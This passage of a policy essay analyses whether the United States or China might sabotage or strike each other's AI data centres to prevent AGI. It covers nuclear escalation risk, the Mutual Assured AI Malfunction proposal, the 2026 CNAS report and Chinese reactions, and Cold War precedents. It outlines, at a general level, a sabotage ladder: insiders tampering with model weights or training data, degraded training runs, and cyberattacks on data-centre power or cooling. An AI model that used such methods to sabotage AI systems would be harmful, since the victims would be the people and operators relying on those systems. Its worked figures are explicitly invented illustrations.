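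Economic measures would probably begin at the same time. China supplies generators and transformers that American data centres need, and the report described by TIME predicts that China would delay shipments if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. Washington could cut off the chips and software that China still buys. These measures might prevent escalation, because a leader under pressure to respond could impose an embargo instead of launching missiles, and could lift it later in return for a settlement. A complete embargo would be less useful, because once two countries have stopped trading, neither can lose any more trade by going to war.

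Taiwan is where a conflict over AI could most easily become a war between great powers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving the island's chip-making and packaging to the United States would take years. A blockade could therefore do more lasting harm to American AI than any conventional strike China could manage on American soil. It would also let China retaliate without attacking the United States directly. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis over Taiwan escalates to war.

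China still has good reasons to stop short of this. An invasion would take months of preparation that American satellites could see, leaving time for bargaining. China would also lose trade and chips in a blockade, although American export controls have already reduced what it can buy. Washington could decide to supply Taiwan without firing on Chinese ships.

If the two navies did fight, the war could turn nuclear. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colby worries less about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional war in which someone uses nuclear weapons locally and the fighting escalates "from there". The Pentagon's current review will recommend more nuclear options for such wars, probably including shorter-range, lower-yield weapons.

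Colby calls these options "credible", and they would make an American threat to retaliate easier to believe. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley object that leaders may see such weapons as more "usable", according to Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy*. Both arguments have merit, because a weapon that a president might use does more to discourage an attack but is also more likely to be used if the attack comes anyway.

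Nuclear forces could go on alert at any point, perhaps within hours of the first strike. China might take warheads out of storage and send its mobile launchers into the countryside. It might do this purely for defence, but American analysts would see the same movements if China were preparing to attack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, guests on 80,000 Hours, expect measures that protect nuclear forces to make accidents more likely. Crews that keep radio silence are harder to recall, and a government that fears losing its communications may let junior commanders decide when to fire.

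China's government says its units launch only on orders from the Central Military Commission, and the Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. Such rules guard against an unauthorised or automatic launch. They would do less to stop a frightened leader from acting on a false warning, and the Modern War Institute at West Point worries that AI could speed up events until human judgement can't keep pace. The two governments could reduce the danger by talking constantly, leaving each other's submarines alone and visibly recalling some forces.

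### Strikes on the homeland and on nuclear command

An attack on the target's own territory is more dangerous than one on its data centres abroad. It kills citizens at home, so the government will find it harder not to retaliate. The target may also misread the attack, because a radar operator who sees missiles approaching can't tell what kind of warhead they carry and may not know for some minutes whether they are heading for a data centre or a command bunker. Officials who already suspect that AI could help an enemy disarm them may mistake the raid for the start of an attempt to do so.

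The risk rises again if a strike damages something that nuclear forces rely on. Strategists call conventional and nuclear systems that share equipment or communications "entangled". The Modern War Institute finds it unclear how far the United States will connect AI-enabled missile defence and data analysis to its nuclear command, and an attacker would know even less. It might bomb a data centre to slow a model's training and accidentally disable software that the target used to detect missiles. The United States and Russia both name interference with their nuclear systems as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons.

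China has a similar problem, because its Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles. After a strike on Chinese data centres, the United States would want to stop China from firing conventional missiles at American bases in Asia. If American forces attacked the launchers and their communications, they could destroy some of China's nuclear forces by mistake, or persuade Beijing that they were trying to. This could lead to nuclear war even if China's leaders had meant to keep their pledge.

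An attacker would be safest sparing every site that might have military links, but this would also spare much of what it wanted to destroy, because the most capable AI campuses are the most likely to do military work.

### What the attacker puts at risk

The earlier example set *C* at 5, a twentieth of the loss from a nuclear war. That may be about right for one exchange of strikes, but it is far too low for a conflict in which the attacker lost much of its AI industry, its supply of Taiwanese chips, and reliable electricity in several cities. If *C* reached 33, a rival would do better not to attack, however small the risk of nuclear war, even if it saw an 80% chance of the leader gaining a decisive advantage.

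Damage to the attacker's own AI programme also undermines the purpose of an attack by the trailing state. If the two sides set each other back by six months, the trailing state is still as far behind as before. It has only postponed the danger, which may be useful if it spends the time protecting its nuclear forces. Equal setbacks are less of a problem for a leading state that attacks, because it keeps its lead.

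The attacker could also lose allies. The United States would probably want to use bases in Japan and elsewhere in the region, and the governments there would know that Chinese missiles could reach them first. They might refuse, particularly if Washington had started the conflict in peacetime. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect new clusters of data centres to change defence planning in the Indo-Pacific, so hosting American computing power could also make allies targets. China has fewer allies to lose, but if it attacked American territory, the United States would have grounds to call on all of its allies.

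### Who would lose more

Estimates of the American lead in computing power vary widely. The ratio cited earlier, for chips that run models, was sixteen to one. *Opposing Data Centers*, a blog that defends the industry and is a weak source for such figures, gives the United States about 74% of the world's AI computing power and China about 14%, a ratio of roughly five to one. To fall to China's level, the United States would have to lose about 81% of its computing power at the lower ratio and 94% at the higher, assuming China lost none.

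China is therefore unlikely to achieve equality by bombing, but the United States has more to lose. If each country lost half, the American loss would be 37% of the world total and the Chinese loss 7%. American companies and investors have also put far more money into AI.

Both countries would find it hard to replace their losses. China has roughly twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States, according to a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that the same blog cites, but it would struggle to buy chips. The United States could design the chips it needed but would depend on Taiwan to make them, and partly on China for the electrical equipment.

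China would probably come off worse in a short exchange of missile strikes, because it has the shorter reach and would recover more slowly. The United States could lose more in a long contest of sabotage, embargoes and blockade. That difference is dangerous because each side would have a reason to shift the conflict to the kind of fighting it was better at.

A third country might gain some ground. On the blog's figures, everyone else has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. If the United States and China each lost half of theirs, that share would rise to about 21%. But many countries would divide it among themselves, and a war over Taiwan would cut off their chip supply too. Russia might gain the most militarily, because its nuclear arsenal would be intact while its two strongest competitors weakened each other, but it would still be far from having AGI. A country that expected to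 benefit would also have a motive to attack one of the two and let it blame the other.

### How large the nuclear risk is

Nobody can measure *r*, but the illustrative percentages below show how it depends on each stage of the escalation. They apply to a conventional attack on a few data centres in the target's homeland, and each is the chance of one stage happening if the previous stage has happened.

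| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target strikes the attacker's data centres | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| The conflict spreads to other infrastructure | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| It becomes a regional war, most likely over Taiwan | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance of nuclear use overall | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

None of the entries in the low or high column seems absurd, yet the totals differ by a factor of about a hundred. The table leaves out shortcuts to nuclear use, such as a false warning on the first night, which would raise every total. But nuclear use at sea might end before anyone attacked a city, so the chance of losing cities is lower than the chance of nuclear use.

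The risk depends heavily on the method of attack. Covert sabotage that killed nobody should carry a risk well below 1%, perhaps too small to influence the decision. A sustained missile campaign against dozens of sites, or one that damaged nuclear command, could carry a risk well above 10%. Any of the three governments would be very unlikely to respond to an isolated strike on a data centre with a deliberate nuclear attack, so nearly all the danger comes from the escalation that might follow.

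In the earlier example, a rival that saw a 5% chance of a decisive advantage would accept a nuclear risk of no more than 0.8%, so it would hold back if it believed either the middle or the high estimate. A rival that put the chance at 80% would accept up to 27.8%, and would not be deterred even if it believed the high estimate. If that rival thought nuclear war five times as bad as subjection, its limit would be 5.6%, and it would hold back only if it believed the risk was close to the high estimate.

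## Whether a threat to attack would be believed

A government that has decided to destroy a rival's AI programme has good reason to keep quiet about it, because a warning would give the target time to copy its files, move its chips and ready its air defences. A government that would rather not attack has to tell the rival what it will do and when, and hope to be believed. The rival can therefore misjudge whether a government is willing to attack. Washington might fully intend to strike a Chinese laboratory that was close to AGI while Beijing dismissed the idea as talk, or Beijing might prepare for an attack that Washington had no intention of making.

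### What a deterrent threat needs

A threat deters only if the target thinks the attacker might well carry it out. The target also has to know which act would trigger the attack and believe that it will be safe if it holds back. Schelling illustrated this last condition with a gunman who threatens to shoot if his victim takes another step. The threat works only if the victim thinks the gunman won't shoot him for standing still.

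A simple calculation shows how these conditions depend on each other, again with invented numbers. Let *B* be what the leader would gain by finishing AGI, *H* the damage it would suffer in an attack, and *s* the chance that the attack stops the programme. The leader thinks its rival will attack with probability *p* if it goes ahead and *q* if it holds back. Going ahead is then worth *B* − *p*·(*s*·*B* + *H*) on average, and holding back is worth −*q*·*H*. The leader will hold back only if:

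*p* > (*B* + *q*·*H*)/(*s*·*B* + *H*)

Suppose, as before, that *B* is 20, *H* is 30 and the attack has a 40% chance of working. If the leader fully trusts its rival not to attack once it holds back, it will hold back when it thinks an attack is otherwise more than 53% likely. If it sees a 20% chance that the rival will attack even if it holds back, that threshold rises to 68%. If it puts that chance at 60% or more, it will not hold back, even if it is certain the rival will carry out its threat.

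In an AI race, a promise not to take advantage of a rival's compliance is hard to believe. A trailing state that threatened the leader would have to promise not to use the leader's pause to overtake it. With China about seven months behind, a year's pause in American laboratories would give China the lead unless China paused too. A leader that threatened a challenger would have an even harder time, because it would be asking the challenger to stay behind for good and trust the leader not to exploit its advantage. The challenger might reasonably prefer to risk an attack.

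It also matters whether the threat is meant to deter a rival from starting something or to make it stop. Schelling used "compellence" for threats meant to make an opponent act, for instance by abandoning something it has already begun. He thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence, partly because the opponent has to be seen giving way. American companies are already working towards AGI, so a Chinese demand that they stop would be compellence. A demand that they never hand AI research over entirely to AI systems would be closer to deterrence, but only until they did so.

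The target also has to guess how the situation looks to the attacker. The attacker's tolerance for nuclear risk depends mainly on how likely it thinks the target is to gain a decisive advantage. American officials who were sure they could never disarm China might assume that Beijing knew this too, and conclude that a Chinese attack would be irrational. If Beijing thought the United States was likely to gain a decisive advantage, Washington would be dismissing a sincere threat.

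### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that states will see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to their survival and will be able to detect and disable it. They conclude that no state will make the attempt, because every state knows this.

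A state's attempt to build superintelligence could threaten other states in two ways. If it kept control of the system, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, it could endanger everyone. The danger of an accident makes a threat to attack somewhat easier to believe, because nuclear weapons offer no protection against one.

The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. A nuclear power mainly deters attack by threatening punishment, which it would gain little by carrying out. MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, in which the target holds back because it expects to fail. A state that wrecks a rival's training run gets something it wants, so its threat to do so is more believable than a threat of nuclear punishment. However, if the target would lose little by failing, it may as well try.

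Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with model weights or training data, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The next step is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply, and after that physical attacks on the data centre itself, which they think will probably be unnecessary. At the top, a desperate state might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

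Their proposals for keeping the peace address several of the conditions above. Governments would explain the ladder of escalation to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a sabotaged power plant for the start of a war. They would agree which AI projects were destabilising and leave ordinary AI services alone. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and develop better cyberweapons to reduce their need for missiles. They would also use inspections to check that each state was complying, perhaps with the help of AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets.

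Inspections would probably help most. If the leading state could prove it had stopped short of the agreed line, its rival would lose its main reason to attack, and the rival's promise not to attack would be easier to believe. But governments that trusted each other enough to admit inspectors would already be much of the way to an arms control agreement and would have less need for threats.

### Whether the premises hold

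MAIM assumes that leaders take AGI seriously enough to fight over it. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is unsure whether China's leaders do. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never. He also expects that any state that built AGI would have to turn it into wealth and military strength step by step, which might sometimes be unworkable. If Chinese leaders agree, they have little reason to attack over AGI, and Washington would have little reason to believe a threat to do so.

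A supporter of MAIM could reply that a few months of startling AI progress might persuade Chinese leaders that they were in danger, and that they would then mean their threats. This is plausible, but it leaves deterrence weak until then. American companies are deciding now where to build and how fast to go, and a threat that Beijing might make in two years does not restrain them.

To deter a rival, a state also has to convince it that its activities can be seen, and the most convincing evidence would often expose the spy or hacked computer that supplied it, so each side may have to rely on the other's suspicions. In Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, an unnamed cybersecurity expert said that a hacking group he traced to the United States had targeted Chinese AI and large language model companies to steal intelligence. Global Times is a state-run newspaper and outsiders cannot check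 the claim, but Chinese officials who believe it will assume that Washington can already see a good deal of what those companies are doing.

Analysts at RAND were early critics of the claim that states could disable a rival's AI programme. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that this could require striking hundreds of targets. Far fewer strikes, however, might still delay a programme by several months.

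The programmes may not stay that vulnerable. Nuclear powers cannot avoid being vulnerable to each other, because nobody has found a good defence against a large missile attack. Under MAIM, each government would have to leave its most valuable industry exposed on purpose, even though it could protect much of it by dispersing and burying data centres. In the example above, suppose such measures cut the attack's chance of success from 40% to 10% and halved the damage. The leader would then lose 17 on average from an attack and gain 20 by going ahead, so it would go ahead even if it was sure of being attacked.

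Some strategists want governments to take these measures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient in the hope of deterring conflict, and Mazarr proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

A state might still bid for dominance even if its rivals could detect and disable the attempt. Delaney restates MAIM as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence, not that the threat of force will stop them racing. If a state has to carry out its threat, deterrence has failed. The leader could also hide its work, speed up, or advance in steps too small to justify an attack, as Wildeford and Delaney expect. Or it could threaten to retaliate, for example by destroying two Chinese data centres for every American one that China hit. China would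 then have to decide whether Washington meant it, and each side's threat would depend on the other side not believing the reply.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the leading AI powers. Events since then do not support this very well. American companies have continued to build larger models, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have publicly named an AI project that it would attack. This may be because nobody has yet made the kind of bid for AI dominance that would justify sabotage. But without an announced threat or a definition of what would trigger an attack, it is hard to tell whether a deterrent exists.

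### Covert sabotage or missiles

Many people would find a threat of sabotage easier to believe than a threat of missile strikes. Sabotage is cheaper, easier to deny, and much less likely to lead to nuclear war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls physical attacks the most dangerous option.

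The United States and China also each claim to have caught the other preparing cyber attacks on its infrastructure. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department and the FBI seized internet domains that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used to target American critical infrastructure. The next day, Global Times reports, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian rejected the charge and accused the United States of planting the means for future large-scale attacks in Chinese infrastructure. His example was the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. Whether or not these accusations are true, governments that make them publicly are unlikely to regard cyber sabotage as an empty threat.

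But sabotage may also be too mild to deter. The table keeps the leader's gain from AGI at 20 and assumes the leader fully trusts its rival not to attack if it holds back. The other figures are again invented.

| Threat | Chance of stopping the programme | Damage to the leader | Leader's average loss if the rival attacks | How likely the leader must think the attack is before it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
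| One covert attempt | 20% | 2 | 6 | Cannot deter |
| Up to ten covert attempts, ending when one works | 89% | 9 | 27 | 75% |
| Missile strike | 40% | 30 | 38 | 53% |

A leader certain to face a single act of sabotage would still go ahead, since it would expect to lose only 6 and gain 20. A long campaign could deter it if each attempt were as likely to succeed as the last. In practice, the leader would improve its defences after the early attempts, and a rival that made ten would struggle to keep its role secret, when that secrecy is much of what makes sabotage safe.

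The threat of a missile strike would deter the leader even if the strike were less likely, but the leader might not believe that its rival would launch one at all. If the leader put the chance at 10%, the threat would be as useless as that of a single covert attempt.

The need for secrecy also makes a threat of sabotage harder to believe. A state can show off missiles in a parade or an exercise and still use them later, but if it shows that it can break into a laboratory's network, the laboratory will fix the flaw. If it ruins a training run so discreetly that the engineers blame their own code, it gains some time, but the rival learns nothing about the consequences of trying again.

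MAIM's escalation ladder partly answers the doubt that a state would carry out a threat to attack. The state could begin with sabotage that everyone believes it is willing to carry out, then move to more violent measures if the leading state continued its AI programme. The leading state would then have to worry about where the process might end, much as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship. But the attacker can stop escalating at any point, and a leading state that expected it to stop before missile strikes would discount the threat of those strikes and of anything more violent.

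### What CNAS proposed

Public discussion of missile strikes on AI programmes increased greatly after CNAS published Stokes's report on 27 August 2026. The nine recommendations in the report's summary do not include an attack, although several headlines presented it as a call to bomb China. The closest recommendation is for the United States to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

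Most of CNAS's other recommendations are conventional. It advises Washington to keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI, track how close frontier systems are to important thresholds, and offer other countries alternatives to Chinese AGI. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, and welcomes Trump and Xi's agreement at their May meeting in Beijing to have officials set up further talks on AI.

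Stokes discusses force as an option. The passages in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) concern what a "laggard state" could do about a rival that was ahead, including sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but China is behind today and would have the same options. According to *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (华侨网, 2026), an article on a Chinese-language Canadian news site, the options also include strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before China has finished it.

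CNAS warns that the race to AGI could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster. It divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, or both have it. But Stokes adds that these phases could blur together if nobody can observe a distinct moment when AGI arrives. An American president would then have no clear point at which to threaten or launch an attack.

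At an online event about a week after publication, Stokes urged the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, replied that attacking data centres over how China might use them in future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers.

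### How China answered

Global Times responded with a furious commentary that called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It warned that ideas from a think tank with close ties to former officials could enter American policy, and argued that no country's chip plants, power grids or supercomputers would be safe once a rival could label them a strategic threat. It was vague about retaliation, saying only that both countries have nuclear weapons and that China "will not let this fantasy succeed".

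Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper, was much more specific in a personal Weibo post on 4 September. According to *胡錫進：美國若敢做這件事 中國應打擊美國本土目標*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, he wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. He suggested putting conventional warheads on intercontinental missiles, which he said would cost a few hundred million yuan each and which China could easily afford. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible, and before the Pentagon's forecast date of 2030.

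The missiles Hu proposes would do limited damage for their price. His proposal is frightening mainly because American officers might mistake the missiles for nuclear ones. Hu said he did not want war, and that China and the United States were more likely to avoid one if China took a firmer attitude and prepared better. He worried that Americans might attack if they thought China would not respond.

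The Chinese government does not seem to have officially replied to the CNAS report. Lin Jian commented on American hacking the day it was published, but he was answering a question about the domain seizures. Global Times often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, and Hu no longer edits it, so neither the paper nor Hu commits Beijing to anything. It would be a mistake for an American planner to treat Hu's post as policy, or for a Chinese official to treat the CNAS report as a war plan.

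### What the public argument does to beliefs

If Beijing starts with a 5% belief that Washington is seriously planning such strikes, and thinks a think-tank report like this is twice as likely to appear if Washington is planning them than if it is not, the report should raise its estimate to just under 10%. The 华侨网 article treats the evidence in roughly this way. It accepts that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but complains that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere.

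A modest rise in Chinese suspicion would not give the United States a useful deterrent. The CNAS report does not specify which Chinese act would lead to an attack, since the proposed exercise is meant to explore that question. Nor can a think tank promise that the United States would not attack if China held back. Chinese leaders who took the report seriously would learn that some Americans were thinking about attacking China, but not how to avoid an attack.

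China would have good reason to protect itself. It could disperse its data centres, improve their air defences and build more nuclear weapons, as Hu recommends. These measures would make a later American threat less credible, and some would alarm Washington. American officials who saw China moving its AI programme underground might conclude that it was about to make a bid for AGI, when it was reacting to public debate in the United States.

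The debate could also do some good. An American president who had counted on a muted Chinese response might reconsider after reading Hu, even if Hu's threats had no official backing. Global Times and CNAS also both want the two countries to talk more about AI. In regular talks, officials could explain which ideas had government support.

The exercise that CNAS recommends would be stronger evidence of serious planning than a think-tank report, because think tanks often publish alarming reports but governments seldom rehearse attacks they are not considering. Suppose Beijing learned of the exercise and thought it ten times as likely to take place if Washington were seriously planning an attack than if it were not. Its estimate of the chance that Washington was doing so would rise from 5% to about 34%. Washington might hold the exercise only to find out whether an attack made sense, and in doing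 so persuade China that it had already decided to attack.

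## How governments have decided in the past and in exercises

Governments have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Three times, a nuclear-armed state considered destroying another great power's nuclear programme but did not attack. American officials wrote down many of their reasons, and most of the important papers are now public.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

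In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The Soviet Union could not hit an American city at the time, but its army could probably have overrun western Europe. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. It also knew little about the Soviet programme. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test was most likely to happen in mid-1953, but it took place the following month.

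Early in 1950 President Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy. They wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They also expected it to fail, because atomic bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender and Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. Some senior officials disagreed. That summer the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. The Air Force suspended the head of its war college after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

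President Eisenhower took the idea more seriously, at least in private. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring Moscow indefinitely might become unbearable. He wondered whether the United States might then have a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment it could choose. Powell also describes the cost of indefinite deterrence as a motive for war.

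Eisenhower ruled out preventive war by the end of 1954. He doubted that victory would gain anything, and asked what Americans would do with a ruined country that stretched from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By then Soviet bombers could also have reached some American cities, if only on one-way missions.

The United States therefore held back from attacking even before the Soviet Union could retaliate against American territory. The danger to Europe, doubts about whether an attack would work and moral revulsion were enough to prevent one. But Truman and Eisenhower also thought the United States could live with a Soviet bomb if it kept a large arsenal of its own. A government could not rely on its arsenal in this way if it expected a rival's AI to make that arsenal useless.

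### The United States and the Chinese bomb, 1961 to 1964

President Kennedy was more alarmed by China's nuclear programme than his predecessors had been by the Soviet one. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces what his government considered. Kennedy raised the problem with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

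Two years later, as American officials prepared to negotiate a nuclear test ban in Moscow, Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a White House meeting about the talks in his diary for 21 June 1963. According to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the diary mentions the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities, but the State Department's published record omits that passage. Kennedy's arms control director, William Foster, remembered the president wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the plants, since China had only a couple.

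The documents that Burr and Richelson found suggest that officials were planning seriously. They drew up contingency plans for air attacks and, after Khrushchev rebuffed them, considered what they could do without him, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, led much of the effort, though he later dismissed it all as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

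China had no nuclear weapons, but it could have attacked Taiwan or reopened the war in Korea in response, and American planners could not be sure that the Soviet Union would stay out. The fullest surviving analysis of an American attack is *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, by the State Department planner Robert Johnson (1964). It reflected the views of several agencies, and much of it would apply to an AI programme with little change.

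Johnson assumed American bombers could disable every known plant without using nuclear weapons. This would stop production for four or five years at best. China would then rebuild, and the United States would have to decide whether to attack again in worse circumstances. A more lasting result would require destroying the research laboratories and probably killing the scientists. Laboratories need not look distinctive, so photographs could not identify them.

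He also doubted that American intelligence had found every plant. The two targets he knew of were an unfinished uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and what the Americans believed was a plutonium reactor at Baotou, and he thought there might be plutonium facilities in two other areas. Baotou was actually a fuel plant, and China was building its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. The Americans had also assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. A raid on both targets would have hit only one important plant, Lanzhou, which the Americans considered less urgent.

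A public warning would have made an attack harder. Johnson expected China to respond by putting air defences around its plants. The warning would also have helped Beijing portray the United States as the aggressor and so justify the bomb. China reacted in much the same way to the CNAS report in 2026, with Hu Xijin calling for more warheads.

The paper's forecast of retaliation is directly relevant to the risk of nuclear war over a data centre. Johnson thought that China, even if it already had a few nuclear weapons, was "exceedingly unlikely" to use them against American forces after a non-nuclear attack, and would keep them to deter further attacks. Meanwhile it might look for a way to cause equal destruction on the other side, for example by bombing an Indian reactor if it was fighting India at the time. This fits the earlier judgement that the main nuclear danger lies in escalation.

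The deciding factor for Johnson, however, was that the Chinese bomb would change little. He reasoned that the United States could still devastate China, while China could do far less in return, so Chinese leaders would be most unlikely to use nuclear weapons first. According to the National Security Archive, an earlier State Department study, from October 1963, described the Chinese bomb as useful mainly for deterring attacks on China's own territory. Johnson concluded that such a capability did not justify "great political costs or high military risks". Some officials objected that he had underrated the danger beyond the next ten years and ignored how an attack might affect other countries thinking of building a bomb.

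On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked American strike on China's nuclear programme but left open joint action with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon* (McCone, 1964) describes another conversation that day. McCone, the CIA director, wanted to send a spy plane over the test site. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that he did not much need to know the date of a test, because he knew a test was inevitable and could think of no political action he would take if he knew the date.

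The CIA also misjudged the date, expecting no test until after the end of the year, but China tested on 16 October. Burr and Richelson add that the president was facing an election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. In the months after the test, his advisers still discussed using force, but only if China first committed major aggression against its neighbours.

In terms of the earlier inequality, Robert Johnson had cut the estimated loss from waiting to almost nothing, so even an attack with small expected losses was no longer worth making. The evidence about China had not changed much since Kennedy had pressed for action. Nobody had prepared a comprehensive study in Kennedy's first two years, and when officials did analyse the problem carefully, the danger looked smaller. That is encouraging, but the reassessment took nearly three years and a change of president, and the United States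 could have attacked if the other side had won the argument.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 is the closest precedent because the target, China, already had nuclear weapons. In March that year, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a small island in the Ussuri river, on their shared border. China had a few dozen nuclear warheads at most, and its bombers and missiles could reach some cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and could have done enormous damage to China's nuclear programme.

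In the summer of 1969 Moscow signalled that it might attack China's nuclear facilities. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. In September a journalist with links to Soviet intelligence hinted at one in a London newspaper. The Nixon administration said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the Sino-Soviet quarrel became a major war.

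Moscow did not attack. Its reasons are less well documented than Washington's, since the most important Soviet records remain closed. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that the defence minister had favoured a massive nuclear attack to remove the Chinese threat for good. He said other officers warned that a few bombs could not subdue such a large country and that the Soviet Union would be drawn into an endless war. Fear of the American response probably mattered too. It is hard to say how much China's small arsenal contributed, because China's size and army would have been a deterrent even without nuclear weapons.

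Chinese leaders believed the threat, or at least thought it too dangerous to ignore. In October most of them left Beijing and the army went on alert. The Soviet prime minister had flown to Beijing in September, and border talks began in October. The threat seems to have persuaded China to negotiate, but it did not stop the nuclear programme. China carried out two more nuclear tests in late September, at the height of the crisis.

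This was both deterrence and compellence, and it worked only for the smaller demand. China could agree to talk about a river border without giving up anything essential. To give up its nuclear weapons, it would have had to trust the state threatening it, and a demand to halt an AI programme would raise the same problem.

### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the main evidence that a government will run a serious risk of nuclear war to stop a change in the balance of power. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The missiles in Cuba and on their way there would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based missiles that could hit the United States.

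Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much this mattered. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it was a grave military change. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought it was mostly a political problem, since the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities. Kennedy said afterwards that the missiles would have appeared to change the balance, and that "appearances contribute to reality". Mueller's point that perceptions matter more than the facts applied to Kennedy even though he had been shown the facts.

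The American demand was narrow. On 22 October Kennedy called on the Soviet Union to dismantle and remove its offensive weapons from Cuba under international supervision. The United States could use spy planes to check whether the missiles had gone, and the Soviet Union would keep all its missiles at home. A state that demanded the end of a rival's AGI programme would be asking the rival to give up much more, and on its own territory, and would find compliance much harder to verify.

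During the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike. He chose a naval blockade, partly because an air strike might not work. The general in charge of tactical air forces told him that a strike would destroy at best 90% of the known missiles. Intelligence analysts eventually identified 24 launchers for the medium-range missiles. If a strike had a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others, it would have had about an 8% chance of destroying all 24.

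An air strike would also have killed Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might have answered in Berlin, where Soviet forces had the advantage. President Kennedy's brother Robert said that a surprise attack on a small country would look like Pearl Harbor. A blockade gave Khrushchev time to think and a way to back down, and the president could still attack if he refused. The blockade could only stop further deliveries, so the president still needed the threat of force to get the missiles already in Cuba removed.

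Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. His aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy had put the odds of war between one in three and even. If Kennedy meant nuclear war, those odds are above the 27.8% limit in the earlier example. That example assumed that the other side was very likely to gain a decisive advantage, which Kennedy almost certainly did not believe about the missiles in Cuba. But he may have meant a smaller war, and a remark like this is only a rough estimate.

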